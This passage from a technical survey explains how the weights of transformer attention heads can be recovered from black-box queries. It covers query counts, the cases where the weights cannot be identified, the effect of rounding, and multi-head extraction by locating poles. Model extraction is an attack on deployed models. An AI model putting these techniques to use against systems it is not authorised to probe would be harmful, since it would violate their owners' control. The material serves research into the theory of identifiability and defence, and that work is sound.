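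- Another has milder requirements but does not apply directly to networks without biases. The subtraction, on the other hand, fails when there are biases. With a bias of 3, ReLU(t + 3) − ReLU(−t + 3) is 2 for t = 1 but 8 for t = 5, so the difference is no longer proportional to t.

Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that the second algorithm can be adapted. Kim and Kim use the same subtraction and then build a functionally equivalent network without a separate learner. They don't limit the number of hidden neurons to d, but they need extra conditions on the network and also exclude biases. Standard feed-forward layers have biases, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, so the extension doesn't yet cover an ordinary transformer layer.

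### Tokens from a fixed vocabulary

A user of a language model can't submit the vector (2, 1), because the interface accepts only tokens from a vocabulary of size V. The user also may not know the vectors that represent those tokens. The following count comes from adapting the theorem's method to this case and is not a result of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

The vocabulary has V tokens, numbered from 1 to V. Token i has a value uᵢ = xᵢ·v and a score Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·Wxⱼ when token j comes last. The learner doesn't know the vectors, so it aims to find the values and scores themselves. The scores form a V × V table, which Elhage and colleagues also use to study what a head does.

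Sending each token alone returns its value, which takes V queries. Next, for every pair of different tokens, the learner sends i followed by j. The answer is an average of two known values:

y = uⱼ + α(uᵢ − uⱼ), with α = σ(Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼⱼ)

If uᵢ and uⱼ differ, α = (y − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − uⱼ), and the log-odds of α are Dᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼⱼ. Order matters because the last token has a special role, so there are V(V − 1) pairs. The total is V + V(V − 1) = V² queries.

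The learner finds only the differences between scores. In any input that ends with token j, subtracting Sⱼⱼ from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the values uᵢ and differences Dᵢⱼ are enough to predict the answer to every sequence. The copy is therefore functionally equivalent to the original. No learner could find out more about the scores, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the answer, just as adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities.

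Two tokens with equal values need separate treatment, because the average of uᵢ and uⱼ is then the same for every α. The solution is to add a third token k with a different value and send i, k, j. Since tokens i and j have the same value, the answer shows how much weight token k has:

β = (y − uⱼ)/(uₖ − uⱼ) = exp(Dₖⱼ) / (exp(Dᵢⱼ) + exp(Dₖⱼ) + 1)

The learner already has Dₖⱼ from the pair k, j, which leaves Dᵢⱼ as the only unknown:

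exp(Dᵢⱼ) = exp(Dₖⱼ)·(1 − β)/β − 1

For example, let "mat" and "sofa" have value 1 and "roof" value 0, and suppose "mat" comes last. The query "sofa mat" returns 1 whatever the two tokens' weights are, so it can't be used to find them. The query "roof mat" returns 1/3, so "roof" has weight 2/3, twice that of "mat", and exp(D) for "roof" is 2. The query "sofa roof mat" returns 2/3, so the weight of "roof" is now β = 1/3. The formula gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so "sofa" has three times the weight of "mat".

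The three-token query replaces the uninformative pair, so the total is still V² queries. After the first V queries, the learner knows which pairs to replace. A suitable third token exists unless all values are equal, in which case the head's output is constant.

Whether the learner needs V² pairs or only d² depends mostly on whether it knows the token vectors. Suppose the vectors are public but the learner can't choose others. Each pair i, j then gives the equation (xᵢ − xⱼ)·Wxⱼ = Dᵢⱼ, which is linear in the d² entries of W. If the vocabulary is large enough and its vectors don't all lie in one flat slice of the space, a suitable set of d² pairs determines W. A learner who doesn't know the vectors has to measure each Dᵢⱼ separately. The table below uses d = 4,096, r = 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

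| Learner's inputs | Formula | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any vectors | d² + d | 16.8 million |
| Any vectors, W of rank at most r | About 5rd + d | 2.6 million |
| Vocabulary tokens with known vectors | d² + d | 16.8 million |
| Vocabulary tokens with unknown vectors | V² | 2.5 billion |

If the scores could be any numbers, there would be V² independent unknowns, and V² would be close to the minimum. But the scores come from a matrix of rank at most r, so the table of differences has rank at most r + 1. With the figures above, the table contains only about 12.9 million independent numbers, so a learner might hope to measure only some pairs and fill in the rest.

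Cai and Zhang's example of a single nonzero row shows why this isn't guaranteed. The row corresponds to a head that weights all tokens equally except one, whose weight depends on which token comes last. If the learner skips a pair that starts with that token, the other pairs give no information about the missing number. Filling in the table works only under further assumptions about how evenly the information is spread, which Cai and Zhang note are hard to check.

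### What the model leaves out

Bhattamishra and colleagues call their setting somewhat simplified and claim no immediate implications for deployed models. Their model has only one layer. In a deeper transformer, the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so a learner can't set them to eⱼ or any other chosen vector. Their model also has only one head, whereas the original transformer had eight per layer. When a model adds several heads together, a learner can no longer recover any single head's weight from the answer.

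The theorem also assumes exact answers. Kim and Kim explicitly assume, for their own algorithm, that the interface returns exact real numbers and that the learner can calculate with them, including exponentials and logarithms, without rounding. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a version that allows small errors in the answers but requires limits on the size of W and v.

The single-head model also leaves out most information about word order. If the last token stays the same, the model returns the same number however the other tokens are arranged, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man today" from "man bites dog today". Transformers therefore add information about position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common ways of doing this, which have very different effects on the recovery method.

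The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position, computed from a formula, to the token's vector. Because the formula is published, a learner who can submit any vector can subtract the position vector beforehand, and the algorithm works as before. Tran and colleagues show that this kind of encoding doesn't change which parameters compute the same function.

Many current models use *rotary* encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that each score depends on the distance between the two tokens. In a two-token input, the last token is at distance zero from itself and distance one from the first token. The two scores therefore involve different matrices, and the term that cancelled in the proof no longer cancels. Two-token inputs also don't test distances greater than one, so a learner would need longer inputs to find out how the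 head scores tokens further apart.

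## Why a constant output makes recovery impossible

A learner who can send any vectors to the attention head recovers W unless v is zero, and a learner limited to vocabulary tokens recovers the score differences unless all tokens have the same value. In both exceptions, the head returns the same number for every input, whatever the scores are, so no algorithm can recover W or the score differences from its answers.

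### No strategy separates settings that compute the same function

Suppose two different settings of a model's parameters, θ and θ′, compute the same function, and a learner wants to find out which one the model uses by querying it. The learner chooses the first query before seeing any answer, so the query is the same in both cases, and because the functions are equal, the answer is the same too. Each later query can depend only on the earlier queries and answers, so it is also the same in both cases, and so is its answer. After any number of queries, the learner has the same record in both cases and makes the same final guess, which is wrong in at least one of them.

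Choosing queries at random doesn't help. The learner could toss all the coins before making any queries, and the argument above applies to every possible list of results, so each final guess is exactly as likely under θ as under θ′. If k different settings compute the same function, the learner's probabilities of naming the right one in each of the k cases sum to at most 1, so in at least one case the probability is 1/k or less.

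Recovery is no easier if the learner only has to come within a distance ε of the true parameters. If the k settings are all more than 2ε apart, no guess is within ε of two of them, so the 1/k limit on the chance of success still holds. When a parameter can be any real number without affecting the output, k can be as large as we like, so no positive chance of success can be guaranteed. The proof also covers interfaces that add random noise, provided the noise depends only on the query and the true answer.

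This proof also applies to harmless symmetries, such as renumbering neurons, because it doesn't require a constant output. But when the output is constant, parameter settings that have nothing in common can compute the same function.

### The same argument in terms of probability

A learner may consider some parameter settings more likely than others before sending any queries. To update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability of the observed answers under that setting, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two settings W and W′ compute the same function, the answers are equally probable under both, so the ratio of the two settings' probabilities stays the same. A learner who considered W twice as likely as W′ beforehand should still consider it twice as likely after a million queries.

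This is true of non-identifiable parameters in general. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) divides the parameters into a part that the data can determine and a part that they can't. Once we know the first part, the data add nothing to our prior knowledge of the second. An analyst can still calculate an interval that contains an entry of W with 95% probability, but the interval comes entirely from the prior.

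The condition "once we know the first part" matters because data can be informative about an unidentified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one, as Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Suppose a learner considers small and large matrices W equally likely, but believes that v is zero in 80% of heads with a small W and in 20% of heads with a large one. On finding that v is zero, the learner should raise the probability of a small W from 50% to 80%, and further queries leave it there. The update comes from the assumed link between v and W, so a learner who assumes no link stays at 50%.

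### One attention head with nothing to average

The single-head model returns a weighted average of the tokens' values xᵢ·v. If v = 0, every value is zero, and so is the average, whatever the weights are. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that W is then not identifiable. The recovery algorithm fails because it divides by a·v, which is zero for any vector a the learner chooses.

With freely chosen vectors, too, the output is constant only when v = 0. A one-token query returns x·v, which changes with any entry of x for which the matching entry of v is nonzero. A constant head therefore always returns 0, so queries reveal nothing about the d² entries of W.

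The learner can still copy the function, since a program that always returns 0 is functionally equivalent to the head. The hidden matrix matters only if something else about the model changes. Suppose one head uses the matrix from the earlier example, with W₁₁ = 0.5, and another uses a matrix that differs only in having W₁₁ = −3. With v = 0, both heads return 0 for the input (2, 0), (1, 0). If the owner later retrains the model and v becomes (1, 0), the first head returns 1.6225 for that input and the second returns 1.0474. The learner could not have used queries sent before the change to predict which value the model would return.

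A learner who can send only vocabulary tokens faces a wider exception. If every token has the same value c, the head returns c for every sequence, because a weighted average of equal numbers is that number. The outputs are then consistent with any values of the V(V − 1) score differences Dᵢⱼ. This can happen even if v is not zero. For example, suppose v = (4, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (1, 0.3), (1, −2) and (1, 5). Each token has value 4, so the head returns 4 for every prompt. A learner who could send any vector would send (2, 0), see 8, and go on to recover W. Whether W is identifiable therefore depends on which inputs the interface accepts, as well as on the parameters.

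Now suppose that one token, k, has a different value, while all the other tokens still share the same value. The two-token and three-token queries from the previous section then recover all the score differences. Each of these queries includes k, and without it none of them would give any information about the scores.

### A constant output that hides nothing

A constant output does not always hide a model's parameters. A logistic model with w = 0 returns the same probability for every input, yet d + 1 queries recover it completely. With d = 2 and b = 0.5, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all return 0.6225, which is a log-odds of 0.5. This gives b = 0.5, w₁ + b = 0.5 and w₂ + b = 0.5, so both weights must be zero.

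A constant output makes a parameter impossible to recover only when another parameter has cancelled its effect. The three identical answers are informative because other weights would have changed them. If w₁ had been 2, the second query would have returned 0.9241. But in the attention head with v = 0, no change to W would have affected any answer, because W affects the output only through how it averages the values, and v = 0 makes those values all the same.

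| Model | When the output is constant | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | w = 0 | Nothing |
| Softmax regression returning probabilities | All classes have the same weights | Only the usual shift common to all classes |
| Attention head, any vectors | v = 0 | The d² entries of W |
| Attention head, vocabulary tokens | All token values are equal | The V(V − 1) score differences |

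Some of a model's parameters can also be impossible to recover even when its output varies. If a ReLU neuron never switches on, its incoming weights can't be recovered from the output, even if the neurons around it are active. The same can happen to the parameters of two attention heads that cancel each other while a third produces the output, and to part of the last layer of a language model whose logits have reduced rank.

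### When the difference vanishes but the output doesn't

A recovery method can also receive constant data from a model whose parameters are recoverable. When a ReLU network follows the attention head, subtracting the output for −X from the output for X gives an unhelpful constant if v, the vector that combines the network's weights, is zero. This can happen even when the network is active.

A network that computes ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(−z₁), where z₁ is the first entry of the head's average z, outputs the absolute value |z₁|. Reversing the sign of every token reverses the sign of z₁ but leaves |z₁| the same, so the difference between the two answers is always zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that W is not identifiable from such differences. Kim and Kim exclude this case by assumption in their version for several heads.

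The separate answers still contain the information needed to recover W. With the matrix W from the earlier example, the input (2, 0), (1, 0) gives z₁ = 1.6225, and the layer returns the same value. No token in that example's six queries has a negative first entry, so taking the absolute value changes none of the answers. A learner who has learned from one-token queries that the network computes |z₁| can therefore recover all of W from the same table.

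The idea works for any ReLU network without biases that the learner already knows, unless the network returns 0 for every vector. Bhattamishra and colleagues don't state this result, but it takes only a few steps to derive:

1. A ReLU network is linear on each of a number of regions. If it doesn't always return 0, there is a region where it computes g·z for some vector g ≠ 0.
2. The learner picks a last token x inside that region and a first token x + a, with a small enough that x + a is in the region too. The head's average is x + αa, which lies between the two tokens and so also in the region.
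3. The layer therefore returns g·x + α(g·a). If g·a ≠ 0, the learner can solve for α, and the log-odds of α are a·Wx.
4. The region has room for d linearly independent choices of x, each with d linearly independent choices of a. The resulting d² equations determine W.

In this one-layer model, W is therefore hidden only if the feed-forward network returns 0 for every vector, which makes the whole output constant. The vanishing difference rules out only one method of recovering W.

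### Outputs that vary only slightly

A trained model is unlikely to have a v that is exactly zero, but a very small v can cause the same problem when the answers contain errors. Bhattamishra and colleagues analyse an interface whose answers may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Repeating a query returns the same inexact number, so the learner can't average the error away. They describe how far v is from zero with a *margin* μ > 0, where each entry of v is either exactly zero or at least μ in absolute value.

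The theorem also assumes that the length of v is at most 1 and that the learner knows an upper bound B ≥ 2 on the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The algorithm is almost the same as before and still uses d + d² queries. To estimate the entry Wᵢⱼ when vᵢ isn't zero, the learner sends eᵢ/B + eⱼ/2 followed by eⱼ/2. The log-odds of the first token's weight are then Wᵢⱼ/(2B), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the weight lies between about 0.38 and 0.62.

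The short tokens thus avoid weights near zero or one, where taking the log-odds magnifies errors most. Errors still grow at three points:

- The learner divides by vᵢ/B to find the weight, which multiplies an error in the answer by up to 2B/μ.
- Taking the log-odds multiplies the error by at most 5.
- Converting the log-odds into Wᵢⱼ multiplies it by 2B.

The combined factor grows as B²/μ. To recover W with a total error of at most ε, it is enough that each answer is accurate to within

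τ ≤ με / (80B²d)

and that the tolerance for the one-token queries is also at most μ/2. If v has zero entries, the first limit is half as large. The permitted tolerance is proportional to μ, so a head with a margin ten times smaller needs answers that are ten times more accurate. With d = 512, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 allows errors of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a margin of 0.001 allows 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The theorem gives no guarantee at μ = 0, where recovery is impossible anyway. Its condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, since it has to cover the worst combination of errors.

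To isolate the effect of rounding, take the earlier matrix with W₁₁ = 0.5, let v = (v₁, 0), and suppose the learner already knows v₁ exactly. The learner sends (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the interface rounds the answer to four decimals.

| v₁ | Exact answer | Rounded answer | Values of W₁₁ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62246 | 1.6225 | 0.5000 to 0.5004 |
| 0.01 | 0.0162246 | 0.0162 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
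| 0.001 | 0.00162246 | 0.0016 | 0.20 to 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000162246 | 0.0002 | Any number above 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000162246 | 0.0000 | Any number |

In the last row, the exact answer lies between 0.00001 and 0.00002 for every W₁₁, so it always rounds to zero. This query therefore gives no more information about W₁₁ than it would if the head were constant.

A learner who can send vectors of any size can get around this problem. This follows from the formulas, although Bhattamishra and colleagues don't discuss it. For v₁ = 0.00001, the learner can make the first token very long and the last token very short, for example (100000.00001, 0) followed by (0.00001, 0). The lengths offset each other in the scores, so the first token's weight is still 0.6225. But the first token's value is now about 1, so the interface returns 0.6225, and the learner can narrow W₁₁ down as well as in the top row.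 The theorem's dependence on the margin therefore comes partly from the short tokens it uses. This method works only if the interface accepts very large numbers and its errors don't grow with them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, errors grow with the size of the numbers because the number of significant digits is roughly fixed.

With a fixed vocabulary, the learner can't lengthen the tokens, and rounding can hide the scores completely. Suppose the tokens' values are 0.301, 0.302 and 0.304. Every answer is an average of these values, so an interface that rounds to two decimals returns 0.30 for every prompt, whatever the scores are. The proof from the start of this section then applies unchanged. More generally, if all values lie within 2τ of each other, an interface with tolerance τ may return the midpoint of their range for every prompt.

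The outcome also depends on where the values fall relative to the rounding cutoffs. If two tokens have values 0.304 and 0.306, the interface returns 0.30 when their weighted average is below 0.305 and 0.31 when it is above. A two-token query then shows which token has more weight, but not how much more.

Rounding can also defeat recovery when v is not small. Kim and Kim tested their algorithm for several heads on models with random weights. It recovered every model when the answers were accurate to 180 digits. When they rounded the answers to double precision (about 16 significant digits), it came within an error of 0.01 for 99 of 100 two-head models with d = 3, but for only one of 100 four-head models. They also prove that for several heads, requiring every v to be nonzero and every W to be different does not put a fixed limit on how much errors can grow.

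### Can a learner prove that the output is constant?

A learner who keeps seeing the same answer can decide whether to give up after d queries, if the model is a single attention head and the answers are exact. The one-token queries e₁, …, e_d return the entries of v, and if all are zero, the head returns 0 for every input of any length. With a vocabulary, V one-token queries are enough, because they show whether all values are equal. Rounded answers also work if the learner knows the margin μ and the tolerance is below μ/2. A zero entry then returns a number below μ/2 in absolute value, and a nonzero entry returns one above μ/2.

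These tests need few queries because the learner knows the form of the function. Suppose instead the learner knows only that an interface accepts prompts of N tokens and might return 0 for all of them, or 1 for exactly one and 0 for the rest. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and N = 5, there are V^N = 3.1 × 10²³ prompts. A learner sending a million queries per second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

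Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that no strategy does much better in the worst case. In her version, the secret is one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and the learner can ask whether any given string is the secret. The argument uses an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the secret, answers "no" to each query, and crosses that string off a list of candidates. As long as at least two strings remain, each is consistent with every earlier answer, so the learner can't be sure which is the secret. Each query removes at most one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For the five-token prompts, the same argument gives V^N − 1.

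A learner who tries the prompts in random order has about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of hitting a single exceptional prompt in a million different queries. If the learner initially considered a constant output and a single exception equally likely, seeing a million zeros should change either probability by less than 10⁻¹⁸.

Angluin's learner knows that an exception exists. Proving that there is none takes one more query, because the last unchecked prompt could be the exception. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) shows that the proof is no shorter even when a teacher who knows the function picks the most informative examples. If the function has an exception, one example identifies it, but if the function is 0 everywhere, the teacher has to show all 2ⁿ inputs.

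In these results, the learner needs more queries than it can practically make. Recovering the hidden W is a different problem, because even querying every possible input would not be enough. The networks of Jagielski and colleagues that output zero almost everywhere pose the first problem, as Angluin's strings do, because a learner who queried every input would learn exactly what such a network does.

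The task is far easier if the learner only needs a function that is almost always right. Angluin shows that, for a fixed error and a fixed chance of failure, the number of random examples needed to approximate the secret grows only in proportion to n. If a million random prompts all return 0, the learner can be 95% confident that fewer than about three prompts in a million return anything else. But out of 3.1 × 10²³ prompts, nearly 10¹⁸ could still return something else.

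Knowing a model's architecture limits the functions it could be computing, which makes a constant output easy to certify for the single head. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that slight uncertainty about the architecture can remove this advantage. A *certificate* is a set of inputs and answers that only one function in a given class matches. Some functions that a transformer can compute have small certificates, whose size grows only as a power of the input length n. But if the learner can't rule out that the model has one more attention head in its last layer and six more numbers in each token's internal vector, every function of the original transformer, including any constant one, needs a certificate of up to 2ⁿ examples.

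The proof builds a family of models that each differ from the original in one place. In each model, the extra head checks whether the input matches a particular pattern of t bits. If it does, two of the extra numbers carry a signal to the output that overrides the original answer. Each of the 2ᵗ patterns has its own altered model. An input matches only one pattern, so one example can expose at most one altered model. If t = n, each pattern is a single input, and the certificate has to include every input.

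Unlike the transformers above, the ones in this theorem return only yes or no, and their attention averages over only the highest-scoring tokens instead of using softmax. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a model that returns logits. However, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found errors in trained transformers that testing had missed. They trained models to recognise correct binary additions, and the models passed extensive checks without a mistake. On a larger set of test inputs, some of the models made errors, and those that did often failed on different inputs from one another.

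The few-query test for v = 0 also depends on the assumed architecture. If the model has two heads whose vectors v are exact opposites, every one-token query returns 0, but longer inputs can return other numbers.

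## Several attention heads: separating contributions that are added together

The models that Kim and Kim study add up the outputs of several heads, as in the example of the pair of opposite heads at the end of the previous section. Each head has its own matrix and vector, W₁ and v₁ for the first, W₂ and v₂ for the second, and so on. The interface returns only the total.

With two heads, a one-token query returns x·v₁ + x·v₂, which is x·(v₁ + v₂). The learner finds the sum of the two vectors but neither vector. If the input is q + a followed by q, the answer is

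q·(v₁ + v₂) + α₁(a·v₁) + α₂(a·v₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the weights that the two heads give the first token. The single-head algorithm solved for one weight and took its log-odds. Here a single equation contains two weights, and the learner doesn't know a·v₁ or a·v₂ either.

Bhattamishra and colleagues solved this problem only in a special case, as Kim and Kim explain. The heads' parameters had to lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and the learner had to know a basis for each. A token from one head's subspace has value zero in all the other heads, so the learner can query the heads one at a time. Kim and Kim's algorithm, published in August 2026, doesn't need these assumptions.

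### Which heads leave a trace

Suppose two heads have the same matrix W. They give the tokens the same weights in every input, so their total is one weighted average of the values x·(v₁ + v₂). A pair with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) gives the same outputs as a pair with v₁ = (5, −3) and v₂ = (−4, 4), because both pairs add up to (1, 1). If all the heads in a model share one W, only the sum of their vectors affects the output. No learner can then recover the individual vectors, by the argument about indistinguishable parameters in the previous section.

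Kim and Kim therefore aim for a *canonical form*. They merge all heads that have the same W into one head, add up their vectors v, and drop the merged head if the sum is zero. Take a model with four heads:

- Two heads have the matrix A, with v = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).
- Two heads have the matrix B, with v = (2, 2) and v = (−2, −2).

The canonical form is a single head with matrix A and v = (1, 1). The two heads with matrix B cancel on every input, so the output is the same for any B, and queries can't reveal that these heads exist. If every head cancels in this way, the canonical form is empty and the model always returns 0.

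Apart from the order of the heads, information is lost only when heads merge or cancel. Kim and Kim prove that two models with the same answers on all three-token inputs have the same canonical form. From here on, H is the number of heads in that form.

Two-token inputs would not be enough. A counterexample follows from the formulas, although Kim and Kim don't give it. Suppose one head has the matrix W and another has −W, with the same v. For a two-token input, the first head's weight is α = σ(s) for some number s, and the second head's is σ(−s) = 1 − α. Their contributions add up to α(a·v) + (1 − α)(a·v) = a·v, whatever W is. With a second copy of the last token, the weights become exp(s)/(exp(s) + 2) and exp(−s)/(exp(−s) + 2). These add up to 0.667 when s = 0 and to 0.7 when s = log 2, so the answers now depend on W.

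### Repeating a token gives each head its own pole

The algorithm uses this effect systematically. The learner picks two vectors, u and q, and sends q + u followed by m copies of q, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Within one head, all the copies of q have the same score. The first token's score is higher by s = u·Wq, which may be negative. With r = exp(s), the first token's weight is

r / (m + r)

As m grows, the copies take weight away from the first token, and they do so more slowly in a head with a larger r. The learner subtracts the answer to q alone, which leaves

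R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H·r_H/(m + r_H)

where c₁ = u·v₁, c₂ = u·v₂ and so on. The formula makes sense for any number m, not only for whole numbers. At m = −r₁ the first denominator is zero and R grows without limit. Such a point is called a *pole*, and R has one pole for each head. The position of a pole gives r, and the logarithm of r gives s.

The learner can't send a negative number of tokens, but it can work out the formula for R from its values at positive m. Putting all the terms over a common denominator turns R into a fraction of two polynomials. The denominator has leading term m^H and H unknown coefficients, and the numerator has another H. For each m, setting R(m) times the denominator equal to the numerator gives a linear equation in the 2H coefficients. The values of R(m) for m = 1 to 2H therefore determine the fraction.

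For example, let d = 1, so that every token, matrix and vector is a single number. The model has two heads. The first has W₁ = log 2 ≈ 0.693 and v₁ = 3, and the second has W₂ = log 4 ≈ 1.386 and v₂ = −1. The learner chooses q = 1 and u = 1.

| Input | m | Answer | R(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 | none |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2.8333 | 0.8333 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.6286 | 0.6286 |
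| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

For two heads, the fraction has the form (Am + B)/(m² + Cm + D). The row for m = 1 gives A + B = 1.2(1 + C + D), and the next three rows give similar equations. Their only solution is A = 2, B = 16, C = 6 and D = 8, so

R(m) = (2m + 16)/(m² + 6m + 8) = 6/(m + 2) − 4/(m + 4)

The poles are at −2 and −4, so the two values of r are 2 and 4. Because u and q are both 1, W₁ and W₂ are the logarithms of these r values, 0.693 and 1.386. The numerators 6 and −4 are the products c·r, so dividing them by 2 and 4 gives v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1. The learner has used five queries to recover four unknowns.

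### Matching heads across queries

When d is larger than 1, one choice of u and q gives only one number, u·Wq, for each head's matrix W. The learner needs d² such numbers per head, from d choices of u combined with d choices of q. The results for each combination come in no particular order, so the learner must work out which results from different combinations belong to the same head.

Suppose there are two heads, and the directions u₁ and q₁ give s = 1 and s = 4, while u₂ and q₁ give s = 2 and s = 7. The learner repeats the procedure with u₁ + u₂ in place of u. Since u·Wq is linear in u, each head's value for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its values for u₁ and u₂. If the new values are 3 and 11, then 1 and 2 come from one head and 4 and 7 from the other. If they are 6 and 8, then 1 and 7 come from one head and 4 and 2 from the other.

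The learner links the remaining results in the same way, using sums of two q directions. It draws the directions at random, so with probability one no wrong combination adds up. Once the results are sorted by head, the learner can find every W and v by solving linear equations.

### Four queries for each unknown

The learner goes through the procedure d² times for the basic combinations, d − 1 times for sums of u directions and d(d − 1) times for sums of q directions. That makes 2d² − 1 rounds of 2H queries each. The learner also queries one of the q vectors alone, and computes the other one-token answers from the recovered vectors v. The total is

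2H(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1

A model with 12 heads and d = 768 takes 28,311,529 queries of at most 25 tokens each, and the learner can send them all in one batch. This is about four times the number of unknowns, which is H(d² + d), or 7,087,104. About two thirds of the excess comes from the matching, since nearly half of the rounds are used only for that. The rest comes from every round returning the values c again, although they depend only on u and the learner already knows them from earlier rounds.

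Those repeated values could replace much of the matching. If all the vectors v differ, the values c show which results belong to the same head when q changes, and the learner can skip the sums of q directions. The count would then be 2H(d² + d − 1) + 1, or 14,174,185 in the example. Kim and Kim don't use this shortcut, and their method also works when several heads have the same v.

The learner needs to know only an upper limit on the number of heads. It uses that limit in place of H in the formula and looks for the fraction with the smallest denominator that fits the answers. Kim and Kim also give a version for matrices of rank at most r, with a query count proportional to Hrd. It applies Cai and Zhang's matrix-sensing theorem to each head and needs about 8H queries for each measurement. With r = 64 and the 5rd measurements that were enough in Cai and Zhang's simulations, the 12-head model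 would still take 23.6 million queries.

### Small errors and nearly identical heads

All of this assumes exact answers. In the two-head example, rounding the five answers and solving the same equations gives the following results.

| Decimals returned | Values of r | W₁ and W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 and 4 | 0.693 and 1.386 |
| 5 | 1.999 and 4.004 | 0.693 and 1.387 |
| 4 | 1.92 and 4.43 | 0.65 and 1.49 |
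| 3 | 1.58 and 15.5 | 0.46 and 2.74 |
| 2 | 1.29 and −5.82 | No solution |

The last row has no solution because r is an exponential and can't be negative. The method is this sensitive because it has to split one smooth, slowly falling curve into two curves of similar shape.

Kim and Kim prove that, for a given model and query directions, the error in the recovered parameters is at most a constant times the error in the answers, provided the error in the answers is small enough. The constant can be enormous, and no single constant works for all models. Their version for inexact answers queries all the one-token inputs directly, which adds 2d − 2 queries.

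Their proof uses two heads that almost cancel. Let d = 1, and suppose one head has W = a and v = 1, while the other has W = a + δ and v = −1. If all tokens lie between −1 and 1, the total output is at most δ in absolute value. With δ = 10⁻⁶, an interface that rounds to five decimals returns 0 for every such input, so the learner can't distinguish a = 0 from a = 1. With a single head, keeping v away from zero was enough to limit the growth of errors. It isn't enough with two heads, because their outputs can nearly cancel even when both values of v are far from zero.

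Longer tokens can make the output larger for a particular δ. But Kim and Kim show that for any deterministic learner with a limited number of queries, some smaller δ makes all-zero answers consistent with both values of a.

Kim and Kim recovered 800 random models from 180-digit answers, with every error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The models had up to eight heads and d up to 128. The largest each had 132,096 unknowns and required 524,273 queries.

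When the answers were rounded to double precision, the learner recovered only one in 100 four-head models with d = 3, and none with eight heads and d = 3 or with four heads and d = 8. Querying the one-token inputs directly raised the first figure to 31 in 100 but did not help in either of the larger settings. Kim and Kim did all the learner's calculations with 180 digits, so these failures were caused only by the rounding of the answers.

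A separate test measured how much errors in the answers grow when the parameters are recovered from them. The median factor was about 7 million for two heads with d = 3, and about 10¹⁵ for four heads with d = 4. Double precision leaves an error of around 10⁻¹⁶ in an answer close to 1, so a factor of 10¹⁵ produces an error of about 0.1 in the parameters.

An interface that returns only the sign of the total can hide almost everything about the matrices. Suppose d = 1 and there are two heads, one with W = a and v = 1 and the other with W = b and v = −1. Kim and Kim show that the learner can then determine only which of a and b is larger. If the vectors v don't add up to zero, recovery from signs is possible, but their proof requires the learner to know several bounds on the model beforehand.

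### Biases and richer answers

A second group, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), achieved multi-head recovery in the same month, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*. They also recover a canonical representative, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time. They extracted a model with token dimension 8 and six heads to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This result conflicts with Kim and Kim's failures on models with d = 8 and just four heads only if the answers in both tests were equally precise. Wang and colleagues describe their test as one under finite precision, which could mean 16 digits or 180.

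Wang and colleagues also deal with biases in the feed-forward layer, which earlier algorithms for one-layer transformers with a single head couldn't handle. Kim and Kim, who exclude biases, need twice as many queries to recover the heads when a feed-forward layer follows them. They can then rebuild the layer with a finite number of further queries, but they can't give a limit on that number that holds for all models.

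The number of queries needed changes greatly if each query returns more than one number. In *Finite Probes Suffice* (September 2026), Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues study stacks of attention layers without feed-forward layers. Each of their queries, which they call probes, returns a vector of d numbers for every token in the input. They ask how many probes are enough to *separate* any two stacks that compute different functions, meaning that the stacks' outputs differ on at least one probe.

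If the learner sees only the final layer's output, 2P + 1 random probes of a fixed length are enough to determine the function, where P is the number of parameters in the whole stack. This is Sontag's count from the first section, applied to attention. Like Sontag's result, it doesn't give a practical way to compute the parameters.

If the learner also sees the output of every intermediate layer, Sarangi and colleagues need only d(2H + 1) + 1 suitably chosen probes for almost every stack, where H is now the largest number of heads in a layer. With 12 heads and d = 768, that is 19,201 probes, regardless of the number of layers. Much of the reduction from 28 million comes from getting more data per probe, since even a one-token probe returns 768 numbers per layer.

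Their procedure for a single head in a single layer needs d + 1 probes. The d one-token probes e₁, e₂, … return the rows of the matrix that computes the tokens' values. The last probe contains the zero vector and all d of these tokens. Because the learner knows every token's value, it can solve for all the attention weights if the value matrix has full rank. The logarithm of the ratio of two weights then gives each entry of the score matrix, as the log-odds did for two tokens.

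## ReLU networks: recovering weights from the points where the slope changes

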